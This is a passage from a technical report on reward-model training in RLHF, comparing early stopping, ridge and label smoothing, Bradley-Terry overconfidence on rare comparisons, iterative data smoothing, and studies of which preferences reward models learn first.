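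Weight decay has little effect in a short run. At every step, the AdamW optimizer shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1 and the nominal training time of 0.0026 estimated for InstructGPT's reward model, the total shrinkage would be about 0.03%. In a run like that, the stopping point does far more than weight decay to prevent a complete fit.

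### Combining ridge with early stopping

Sonthalia and colleagues calculate how strong a ridge penalty must be before early stopping no longer helps. They assume that the true weights differ from the starting weights by random amounts with mean zero and the same variance b² in every direction. The threshold is

λ* = V/(nb²),

which is also the penalty that gives the lowest error when training runs to the end. At or above λ*, further training keeps lowering the expected error, so stopping early can only hurt. Below it, the best stopping time for a single direction is approximately

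best t = log[(V + nsb²)/(V − nλb²)] / (s + λ).

In the three-direction example, λ* is 0.01. The best stopping time for accuracy is 69 without a penalty, 92 at λ = 0.005 and 158 at λ = 0.009, and it goes to infinity as λ approaches 0.01.

Sonthalia and colleagues checked the threshold on features from 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using simulated labels and six learning-rate schedules. With a penalty of half λ*, early stopping still generally helped, but less than it did without a penalty. With a penalty of 1.5 times λ*, the error fell throughout training under all six schedules.

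A developer could therefore replace early stopping with a well-chosen penalty, setting λ instead of t. But λ* depends on how large the true weights are relative to the noise, which nobody knows for human preferences. The penalty also would not remove the bias against weak directions, since the fully trained model at λ* still learns only half of the accuracy weight.

### Does it matter which one a developer uses?

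Early stopping is exactly equivalent to the penalty q, but a developer could write down q only after computing the eigenvalues. In practice, developers would use ordinary ridge, which can do much worse than early stopping.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, for every problem in a broad class, well-stopped gradient descent has at most a constant multiple of ridge's prediction error on new data. Unlike the 1.69 bound, this result doesn't require averaging over true weights that favour no direction, but its constant can be larger than 1.69. On some problems, ridge's error is larger than that of gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the dataset size n, even with the best possible λ.

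Ridge does worse than early stopping when the true weights lie mostly along strong directions. A penalty large enough to control noise along the weak directions also shrinks the strong ones, where the data are reliable. In one such case, where the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i², the error of ridge falls no faster than n^(−0.80), while gradient descent achieves n^(−0.89). When the true weights lie more along weak directions, both methods achieve the same rate. So early stopping has a clear advantage over ridge when its implied prior is right, meaning annotators care mostly about the qualities that already separate the responses.

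These results assume a correctly specified linear model and features that become independent after a suitable rescaling. A language model's hidden states may satisfy neither condition. Reward model training also commonly uses each pair only once, which is closer to single-pass *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), where each update uses a fresh example. Wu and colleagues find that neither SGD nor full gradient descent is always better. On one problem they construct, the error of gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, while the error of SGD falls roughly as (log n)/n. In a single pass, the learning rate times the number of examples corresponds to training time, up to a logarithmic factor, so a developer who trains for one epoch still sets the strength of the implicit penalty through the learning rate.

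Both methods favour strong directions, but the ridge penalty makes this assumption explicit in the loss function, so others can examine it more easily. In the linear case, λ and the data determine the ridge solution, whichever optimizer finds it. The weights of a stopped run depend on the combination of step count, learning rates, batch size and optimizer.

### General penalties on reward models

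Developers also penalize reward models with *label smoothing*, which replaces certain labels with less certain ones. *RRPO* (2025) uses it to reduce overconfidence in a reward model for emotional speech. It gives each of K categories a probability of ε/K, then adds the remaining 1 − ε to the labelled category. For a preference pair with ε = 0.1, the target probability becomes 0.95, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94 instead of at infinity. When margins are small, label smoothing multiplies the full fit by 0.9 along every direction, so unlike early stopping, it does not change the rankings. In that case, a developer could undo its effect on the policy by adjusting β.

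*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends *reward centring*, which keeps the average score near zero, to stabilise reinforcement learning. In *BaseReward*, a study of reward models for images and text, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty proportional to the average of (r_chosen + r_rejected)². Performance generally declined as they raised its weight from 0 to 0.1, so they left the penalty out of their final model.

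In a linear model, this penalty affects some directions more than others. Suppose the two responses to a prompt usually share some quality that varies between prompts, such as whether they are refusals. The sum of their scores then varies a lot with that quality, while the difference varies little. The penalty pushes the weight on the quality towards zero, and the pairs provide little evidence to counter this. Early stopping also limits what the model learns about such qualities.

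*Hidden-state regularisation* acts on the model's features. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the language model's text-generating layer beside the reward layer and adds a text-generation loss, which limits how much preference training can change the features in the shared network. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the same technique for its reward model.

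*Weight averaging* combines several reward models fine-tuned from the same starting model with different settings. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) averages six. For linear models, averaging the weights also averages the filters, so a preference that every run would learn only late remains mostly unlearned, and a bias that every run learned survives. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) observed bias survive in practice. A weight-averaged reward model and two other designs meant to resist exploitation all scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and the policies trained on them became more biased.

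### Penalties aimed at a named feature

Neither these general methods nor early stopping lets a developer change the influence of only one quality, such as length. With early stopping, a single stopping point sets the fraction learned along every direction. Developers who know which feature they want to suppress can use more direct methods.

The simplest approach is to subtract a length penalty from the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes this as a baseline, with a penalty of 0.001 per character. An extra 1,000 characters then lowers a response's score by 1 point, which reduces its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 27% in an otherwise even comparison. The paper's own method adjusts neurons associated with five named biases while the reward model is scoring. It sets the number of neurons to adjust for each bias by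 searching 16,807 combinations on validation data.

Other methods try to separate length from quality. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* describes one that trains two output layers and, after training, discards the one that captures the preference for length. *CoLD* (2025) lists several more, including one that uses regression to estimate how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimate. Such corrections do not always help. Zhang and colleagues found no improvement when they divided each score by the logarithm of the response's length.

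*HARVE* (2026) can target features that have no simple formula. It collects pairs of responses where a reward model preferred the one that exploits some weakness over a better response, and averages the differences between their hidden states. The method then removes this average direction in feature space from the weights of the final linear layer. The direction depends on the developer's examples, so it need not be an eigenvector of M or have any particular eigenvalue.

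A penalty can also target inconsistent scoring. *reWordBench* (2025) penalises a reward model for changing its score when a response is paraphrased. The resulting model was more robust, even to changes very different from paraphrasing. A language model acting as judge also preferred the outputs selected with this reward model to those selected with a conventionally trained one. Robustness did not improve on safety prompts, probably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

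Removing a feature entirely can also remove something annotators wanted. In the three-direction example, deleting the length weight from the model stopped at t = 10 corrects the earlier ranking, putting the shorter response ahead by 0.11. But if the shorter response were more accurate by only 0.1 units, the full fit would score the longer one 0.1 higher, while the edited model would wrongly score the shorter one 0.04 higher. The edit also leaves the accuracy weight at 0.38, far below its fully fitted value of 4.

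## Confidence and rare comparisons under the Bradley-Terry loss

Training on the Bradley-Terry loss continues to widen margins after least squares would have reached its target of 2. Take one pair with a feature difference of 1 and a weight that starts at 0. Let t be the plain sum of learning rates again, without the factor of four absorbed into the spectral filter. Gradient descent then widens the margin m at the rate

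dm/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m), which gives m + e^m = 1 + t.

| Training time t | Margin, least squares | Margin, Bradley-Terry loss | Predicted probability, Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.57 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 6.90 | 0.999 |

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, once the margin between two responses' rewards is wide, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to it. The model eventually assigns 99.9% probability to a preference that one annotator expressed once.

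### When the complete fit lies at infinity

Repeated comparisons can keep a margin finite if annotators disagree about the same two responses. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* recounts Ford's 1957 proof that, in a model with a separate score for every response, the best-fitting scores are finite exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Without such chains, the fitted probability of some outcomes can be 0 or 1. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treat this as a case of the infinite estimates already known from logistic regression. In a dataset like HH-RLHF, each response appears in about one comparison, so every response has either only won or only lost, and the condition fails.

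A linear reward model has the same problem when some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly. Such weights always exist if the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs. A last layer with a few thousand features can't meet this condition for tens of thousands of pairs, but a whole network has far more weights than there are pairs.

The weights then grow forever, but their direction converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that

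w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is the *maximum-margin* solution. Among all weight vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest margin in the training data as large as possible.

The loss scales each pair's gradient by a factor that depends on the pair's margin m. At the start of training, when every margin is 0, this factor is the same for all pairs, so the first steps follow the average feature difference. At large margins the factor is close to e^(−m), so a pair with a margin of 5 has about 20 times as much effect on the weights as one with a margin of 8. Eventually, only the pairs with the smallest margins still affect the direction of the weights. When labels are noisy, many of these are pairs on which the annotator made a mistake or held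 a minority view.

In an invented example, a reward model again uses length (in hundreds of words) and correctness. In nine of ten pairs, the chosen response is correct and 200 words longer than the rejected one, which is wrong, so z = (2, 1). In the tenth pair, the correct response is 100 words shorter than the wrong one. If the annotator chooses the correct response, z = (−1, 1). If the annotator errs, z = (1, −1).

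| Label on the tenth pair | Direction at the first step (length : correctness) | Direction of the complete fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.7 : 1 | 0 : 1 |
| Mistaken | 1.9 : 0.8 | 2 : −1 |

The tenth label barely affects the first step, but it affects the complete fit so much that one mistake makes the model penalise correctness. If the label is right, stopping before about t = 6 is harmful because the model still puts more weight on length than on correctness. If the label is wrong, the correctness weight stays positive until about t = 120. Stopping between those times gives correctness a positive weight in both cases, but the model ranks a correct response above an incorrect one that is 100 words longer only if the tenth label was right.

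The direction of the weights changes very slowly late in training. Soudry and colleagues show that its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the distance reached at step 1,000 therefore takes until about step 1,000,000. Soudry and colleagues argue that this is a reason to keep training after the model classifies every example correctly, even while validation loss rises, because the direction may still be improving. This argument against early stopping is sound when labels are clean. The result holds only for plain gradient descent, and Adam can lead to a different direction.

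### Stopped descent and converged descent

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies training on noisy labels that the model can fit perfectly. In its data model, feature vectors follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and a true weight vector w* sets the probability of each label through the sigmoid. For a reward model, the feature vector is the difference z. The typical size of the true margins is bounded, so even w* mispredicts a constant share of choices. The features also vary in at least n independent directions, where n is the number of pairs, so some weights fit every training label, including the noisy ones.

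They measure three errors on new pairs: the average Bradley-Terry loss, the share of pairs ranked against the label, and the calibration error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities. Writing "excess" for the amount above what w* achieves, they show that

excess misranking ≤ 2√(calibration error) ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

An excess loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. It also guarantees at most 20 percentage points of extra misranking. However, a small calibration error and little extra misranking don't guarantee a small excess loss.

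Their first theorem concerns stopping when the training loss falls to the level achieved by a truncated version of w*, which keeps only the k components that contribute most to the true margins. If k grows slowly enough with n, the excess loss goes to zero as data accumulate, for every problem that fits the data model. By the inequality above, the calibration error and the excess misranking also go to zero. The speed depends on the problem. If the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i² and the i-th direction contributes 1/i² to the average squared margin, the bound on the excess loss falls roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many pairs. If the contributions fall as 1/i⁴, a later stopping time gives a bound of about n^(−2/3).

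Without early stopping, the loss on new pairs grows to infinity. As the weights grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, while the true ones lie in between, so the model is eventually almost certain of many choices that annotators did not make. The calibration error stays above a positive constant regardless of the amount of data. Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 observations and 2,000 features. The loss and misranking on new data were near their best at a suitable stopping time and rose as the model began to fit every label.

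A developer could correct some of the overconfidence after training by dividing every score by a constant, but this would not change the ranking, and a further theorem shows that the ranking suffers too. The theorem assumes that a limited number of directions carry the true preference and that the number of varying directions is around n log n. Every model that fits all the training labels then misranks new pairs more often than w* does, by at least a constant divided by √(log n). Halving that bound requires quadrupling log n, for example by increasing the dataset from 1,000 pairs to 10¹². Under weak conditions, the number of pairs needed by gradient descent stopped at a suitable point grows only as a power of the accuracy required. This comparison is only with models that fit every training label, so it does not show that one extra epoch would do serious harm.

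Ranking and calibration are also partly separate in real reward models. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) converted the scores that reward models from RewardBench 2 gave to four responses into probabilities of being the best, and compared these with how often each response was the best. Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with benchmark accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The study compares different finished models, so it can't establish whether training length caused any of the miscalibration.

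Early stopping is less closely linked to ridge under the Bradley-Terry loss than in least squares. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after training time t with the ridge solution whose penalty is λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, with λ = 1/t. For any smooth convex loss and any t, the stopped weight vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge vector, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, two reward models 45 degrees apart would rank a quarter of all pairs in opposite orders.

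Wu and colleagues note that the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. When the data are separable, both paths converge to the maximum-margin direction, and under a common condition on the hardest pairs, the distance between the paths also goes to zero. But in one dataset of two points, that distance grows without limit, although extremely slowly.

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) approach the same question through the loss in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*. They show that the training loss at the stopped weights, plus λ/4 times the weights' squared size, is no greater than the minimum over all weights of the training loss plus λ times their squared size. For any smooth convex loss, gradient descent therefore reaches a low training loss without needlessly large weights. In their logistic regression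 experiments, the two methods gave similar prediction errors, much closer than the worst-case angle would suggest.

Wu and colleagues define their stopping time using w*, so applying it would require developers to know the training loss of the true reward. Developers who knew the true reward would not need to train a reward model. Wu and colleagues say that this is not a practical algorithm and that the theorem describes gradient descent with an optimally tuned stopping time. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists on the gradient descent path, but developers have to find it by other means, and the calibration guarantee doesn't extend to the stopping point they choose.

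### When annotators differ

The calibration result also assumes that one Bradley-Terry model with linear scores generated all the labels, so that any disagreement among annotators is due to chance. For cases where this is false, Wu and colleagues redefine w* as the linear model with the lowest expected loss. Under a mild condition on the features, the stopped run still approaches that loss, but the inequality used to infer good calibration and rankings from a low loss may no longer hold.

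Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, recover the ranking result for one kind of violation. Their examples form two clusters, and each label has a fixed chance of being flipped. The weights that minimise the expected loss are a multiple of the best classifier's weights, so they give the right order but may give the wrong probabilities. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% flipped labels, the error on new data fell and then rose again as training neared a complete fit. They prove that, for features whose eigenvalues decay quickly, no method can reduce the error at a faster rate than well-stopped gradient descent, while models that fit every label can need exponentially more data. This stopping rule also requires knowing the length of the best classifier's weights, because it stops training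 when the learned weights reach four times that length.

Random flips are a mild form of disagreement because they affect all examples equally. People with different values disagree more on some questions than on others, and a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the fitted scores then follow the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. In the theorem, the annotator's identity is hidden context, which affects the choice but is not available to the reward model.

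Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average win rate of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A. Even with unlimited data and a complete fit, the model would settle the disagreement by average win rate, a rule that no annotator chose.

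*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that this result describes a limit with infinitely many comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores. Real training uses few comparisons and a parametric model that must generalise across prompts. When comparisons are few and training also stops early, the aggregation rule depends on which options annotators saw.

### Three options and one misleading comparison

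Zhu and colleagues isolate the problem of rare comparisons using three options that share no features. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times and options 1 and 3 once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 should win about 731 of its comparisons with option 2, so the fitted reward gap between them is log(731/269) = 1.0, which matches the true gap.

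Option 3 has a probability of 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 of winning its single comparison with option 1. If it wins, it has never lost, so raising its score always improves the fit, and the complete fit places it infinitely far above option 1. A policy that maximises this score would choose option 3, whose true reward is 0. If option 1 wins, the complete fit places option 3 infinitely far below it. The order is right, but the model assigns probability 1 to a preference whose true probability is 0.73. Rescaling the scores cannot fix either case, because one gap is already the right size and the other is infinite.

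More data doesn't always help. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any dataset size n above 500, there is a three-option problem where the expected loss of the complete fit is arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, each comparison has a 1 in n chance of involving option 3. The probability that exactly one comparison does so is at least 0.36, and the probability that this comparison is misleading is about 0.27. Multiplying these probabilities and rounding down gives 0.09.

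Gradient descent takes a long time to produce this error. Suppose option 3 wins its one comparison and all scores start at 0. By t = 10, option 1 has a score of about 0.49 and option 2 about −0.49, while option 3 has barely moved from 0. Option 3 overtakes option 1 only at about t = 600. A developer who stops training between those times gets a model that correctly scores option 1 highest, despite the misleading label.

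### Scores as wins minus losses

Zhu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why one or two epochs work well in practice. If all scores start equal, then after a single step of gradient descent on the whole dataset,

r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)],

where α is the learning rate, with the factor of one half and the division by n absorbed into it. At equal scores, every comparison raises the winner and lowers the loser by the same amount, so the step simply counts.

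Now add a fourth option that won all five of its comparisons, each against option 2. Keep the misleading result for option 3.

| Option | Wins | Losses | Score after one step (in units of α) | Score under the complete fit, relative to option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 269 | 736 | −467 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Infinite |

The stopped model rightly ignores option 3, but it also nearly ignores option 4, giving it a score about a hundredth of option 1's. Option 4's five wins in five comparisons against option 2 are some evidence that it is better than option 1, though not conclusive, since an option only as good as option 1 would win all five about 21% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, estimates that option 4 beats option 2 with probability 6/7. That corresponds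 to a score gap of 1.8 over option 2, compared with 1.0 for option 1. A reasonable estimate therefore puts option 4 ahead of option 1. The complete fit does too, but with far too much certainty, while the stopped model puts option 4 far behind.

Early stopping pulls the scores of rarely compared options towards their starting values, so an option that had lost all five of its comparisons would score −5, far above option 2. But a policy is trained to maximize the score, so in practice the pull penalizes good options that annotators rarely saw. Deliberate pessimism, which Zhu and colleagues also describe, would lower poor rare options too, because it subtracts more from an option's score the less often the option appears in the data.

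The stopping point affects the ranking because annotators compare some pairs of options more often than others. If they compared every pair equally often and all scores started equal, every checkpoint would rank the options by number of wins, which is also the Borda order, and the stopping point would affect only the size of the margins. Whenever two options had the same score, the model would predict the same number of wins for each, so the next step would move the one with more actual wins ahead, and an option with fewer wins could never overtake it. With uneven coverage, the early ranking depends heavily on how often each option appeared, and this dependence fades as training continues.

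Language models share features between responses, so the counting applies to features rather than to whole responses. A response that no annotator has seen can still get a high score if its features are common among winners. But a feature that appears in only five pairs out of a thousand gets a small weight, even if it determined the preference in all five.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the labels during training. In *iterative data smoothing*, each epoch first updates the model and then moves every label towards the model's own prediction:

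new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability.

When annotators compared a pair often, the scores change faster than the label, so the model learns the preference before the label weakens, but for a rare pair the label changes faster than the scores. For example, suppose β = 0.7, the value used in the neural network experiments, and option 3 won its misleading comparison with option 1. After the model has learned the gap between options 1 and 2, it gives option 3 a 38% chance of beating option 1. The label for that comparison then drops from 1 to 0.57 and, an epoch later, to 0.44, which slightly favours option 1.

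But the method can't distinguish misleading rare labels from correct ones, so it weakens both. In the same model, option 4 has about a 62% chance of beating option 2. Its five labels drift from 1 to 0.73 and then to 0.65, which removes most of the evidence for option 4.

Training with iterative data smoothing also needs to stop early. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the only stationary point is a model that gives every option the same score, because the labels eventually follow the predictions to one half. Their guarantee of accurate scores for common pairs requires β times the number of updates to be small, so it applies only if training stops early enough. In their neural network experiments, β is 0.7 and the labels update once per epoch, so that product passes 1 in the second epoch and the guarantee doesn't explain the results. They also found it helpful to restore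 the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch. A second version of the algorithm, which weights each pair by the model's confidence, has the true rewards as a possible stationary point, but it performed worse and also overfitted.

The main experiment trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on the HH-RLHF responses. Under standard training, the loss on test pairs began to rise after one or two epochs. With iterative data smoothing, it kept falling, then levelled off. The larger models improved more after the first epoch, perhaps because their predictions made better labels. Under standard training, test accuracy dropped less on a dataset of summaries than on HH-RLHF, so the benefit of smoothing varies with the data.

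These results date from 2024 and come from small models. A 6-billion-weight reward model, rather than human annotators, produced the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. The experiment therefore satisfies the assumption of a single underlying reward by construction and doesn't test what smoothing does when people disagree. The algorithm would not distinguish a minority's judgments on a rare topic from option 3's lucky win.

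In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) develop the idea further for preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They distinguish two errors that arise from sparse data: poor options that look good and good options that look poor. They criticise earlier label updates, including iterative data smoothing, for not guaranteeing that a model with initial preferences stays close to them on rarely compared pairs. Their own rule moves each label towards the value at which the pair would stop affecting training. They prove that the learned preference then stays near its initial value for rarely compared pairs and converges to the observed frequencies for common ones.

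Adding this rule to the paper's method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of response quality, by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points across four setups with 8-billion-parameter models. This supports the general approach, but the baselines did not include iterative data smoothing, and the experiments did not measure a reward model's loss over many epochs.

Later work on reward models has tested fixed label smoothing, a simpler method. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a language model to output its preference as a token, calls smoothing critical for its reward models, although earlier experience with smoothing in language models had been discouraging. With the setting used earlier, fixed smoothing gives the best margin a finite value of 2.94, so the weights no longer diverge. It can't correct the order in the three-option example, because a complete fit would still put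 option 3 ahead of option 1 by 2.94.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tested whether smoothing makes a music reward model less sensitive to the stopping point. The model trained first on machine-generated labels and then on human ones. With smoothing in the first stage, accuracy on human preferences stayed within about a percentage point of 75.3% from 2,000 to 20,000 steps. Without it, accuracy depended more on when training stopped. After the second stage, the smoothed model reached 77.8% accuracy on musicality, compared with 75.2% without smoothing. Even with smoothing, the team stopped training after 1.5 epochs to avoid overfitting to specific patterns.

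## Which preferences are learned first

The spectral filter predicts which preferences a linear model learns first. To find out what a real reward model learns first, researchers have to save checkpoints throughout a run and test them on different kinds of pairs. In *WorldPM*, a large study of this sort, Wang and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with more net votes.

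### Longer answers come first

Wang and colleagues split their validation pairs by length. When voters preferred the longer answer, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly very early on and stayed near that level. When voters preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so each doubling of the data raised it by about the same amount.

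A model that ranked answers only by length would score 100% on the first set of pairs and 0% on the second, so even the early model had learned something besides length. But it favored longer answers more than voters did. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer had more votes in 59.6% of pairs in a smaller StackExchange dataset. If the *WorldPM* data are similar, the early model chose the longer answer about 66% of the time.

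Wang and colleagues measured this reliance with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. With the figures above, phi would be about 0.32 between length and the model's choices and 0.19 between length and the votes. They also found that the model's choices correlated more strongly with length and Markdown formatting than the votes did. This gap tended to shrink with further training and in larger models. A reward model stopped early in such a run therefore exaggerates a preference that voters have.

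Their explanation is that the model quickly fits the majority pattern, then has to find features that account for both kinds of pairs in order to fit the rest. The spectral filter offers a compatible explanation, because answers to the same question often differ a lot in length. Neither explanation requires voters to care most about length.

### What changes later in the run

The same models also took tests built from other sources, and their losses moved in different directions as training continued.

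| What the test pairs measure | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Correctness in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | No generalisation | Falls on some tests, rises on others | Loss falls |
| Preferences of crowd workers, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

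Style explains part of the results in the last row. Wang and colleagues adjusted the results for length and formatting. For the crowd workers and GPT-4, the gap between the adjusted and unadjusted results widened during training, as expected if these judges liked long, formatted answers and the model was learning to discount them. The adjustment made little difference for the trained annotators. Even with the adjustment, more training data did not improve the results on these tests, and Wang and colleagues did not determine why.

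A developer who judged checkpoints by their agreement with crowd preferences would thus see little reason to continue training, while one who tested them on planted errors would want to keep going. Both would be reading the results correctly but giving priority to different qualities.

Safety judgments also changed during training. The loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off. The loss rose late in training on harmless requests that look dangerous, where the better response is to answer. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing caution. If they are right, choosing between an earlier and a later checkpoint partly means choosing how readily to refuse.

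Near 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly, while its gradients spiked and then settled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences, though one loss curve can't establish that. A developer who had stopped at 12 million pairs would have had no warning of the drop.

### Fresh pairs and repeated pairs

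*WorldPM* used each pair only once, so an early checkpoint has had both less training time and fewer judgments to learn from. Two side experiments with the 7-billion-weight model help to separate these effects. One kept the number of steps at 256 and raised the batch size from 2,500 to 40,000. Performance kept improving, although the training time did not change. The other varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, a tenfold range in training time, and final performance was about the same.

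The number of distinct pairs seems to have mattered more for overall performance than training time did. This weakens the case that the *WorldPM* curves directly show the spectral filter, which describes repeated training on fixed data. The reported results of the side experiments do not include separate accuracy figures for pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, so it is unclear whether accuracy on those pairs depends more on training time.

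Most preference datasets are far smaller than 15 million pairs, so training for longer usually means repeating them. Singhal and colleagues studied this case in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three datasets. They averaged each training pair's margin over every epoch after the first. Most averages were near zero, so the model had learned little about most pairs. Where it was confident, its choices tracked response length, including in nearly all of its confident errors. These averages show which pairs are easy, but not which ones the model learned first.

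They also removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On StackExchange, it fell from 70% to 61.9%, and almost no correlation remained between score and length, so the StackExchange model could learn something besides length. On a dataset of synthetic dialogue preferences, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

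More recent reward models still rely on style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. It ranked 87.6% of test pairs correctly when the better response was also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% when the worse response was. They then reweighted the training pairs to reduce this gap and retrained the model. The lower figure rose by 14.2 percentage points and the higher one fell by 14.0, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

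As a side effect, the new weights lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on pairs where the prompt is sensitive but deserves an answer and style favours the better response. *Patterning in Practice* traces much of this drop to the 2,112 training pairs, out of 74,508, in which annotators had rejected a short refusal. A large part of what the model had learned about unnecessary refusals therefore came from less than 3% of its data.

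### What finished reward models have memorised

With repeated data, a model can get an exception right in two ways. It can learn a rule that covers similar cases, or it can memorise that particular pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separate the two with a measure called *counterfactual memorization*:

memorization of a pair = P(correct ranking | pair in the training data) − P(correct ranking | pair held out).

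A pair that models rank correctly 90% of the time after training on it, but only 40% of the time otherwise, has a memorization of 0.5. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated both probabilities by training a 1-billion-weight Llama model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They kept all of a person's pairs together, so no model could learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

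They used two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses from 21 language models. The part of Community Alignment that they used has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, with every response written by the same model. Training lasted three epochs, although validation results were best after one. By the end, accuracy had slipped from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch, which is a sign of memorization. (Repetition can't explain the sudden drop in *WorldPM*, which happened within a single pass.)

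On unseen pairs, the models did best when the preferred response was longer, more complex or more compliant. They had to memorise many of the exceptions, which in PRISM included very brief answers and refusals that people had preferred to an attempted answer. The *WorldPM* model got better at ranking unseen pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, so it was learning something general. The smaller models here fitted such pairs in training but still tended to favour the longer answer on new ones.

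The reward models also learned facts about how the datasets were made. In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which language model had written each response. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from certain models, mostly the ones people liked, and had to memorise the cases where someone preferred a response from a less popular model.

In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, who made up about 14% of users. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. But nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. The reward models' inputs did not include education level or recruitment wave, so the difference must have come from the prompts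 and choices.

This is the most direct evidence here that a reward model can learn one group's preferences differently from another's, but it comes from finished models, so it does not show when the difference arose. Stopping sooner would probably leave more of this group's training pairs unlearned. Training longer might not help new users from the group, because memorised judgments do not carry over to new prompts.

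It is harder to explain why the models memorised pairs more when people had a strong preference than when they were nearly indifferent. For PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each preference, which may partly explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared for Community Alignment, where the loss did not include preference strength. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that models widen the margins of easy pairs because this safely reduces the loss. But under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair has less effect on the weights as its margin grows, so the loss alone should shift training towards harder pairs.

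The figures are associations, estimated with a second model that predicts memorization from features of each pair. Each pair was absent from only five runs. A smaller replication with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results.

### Why some preferences are faster

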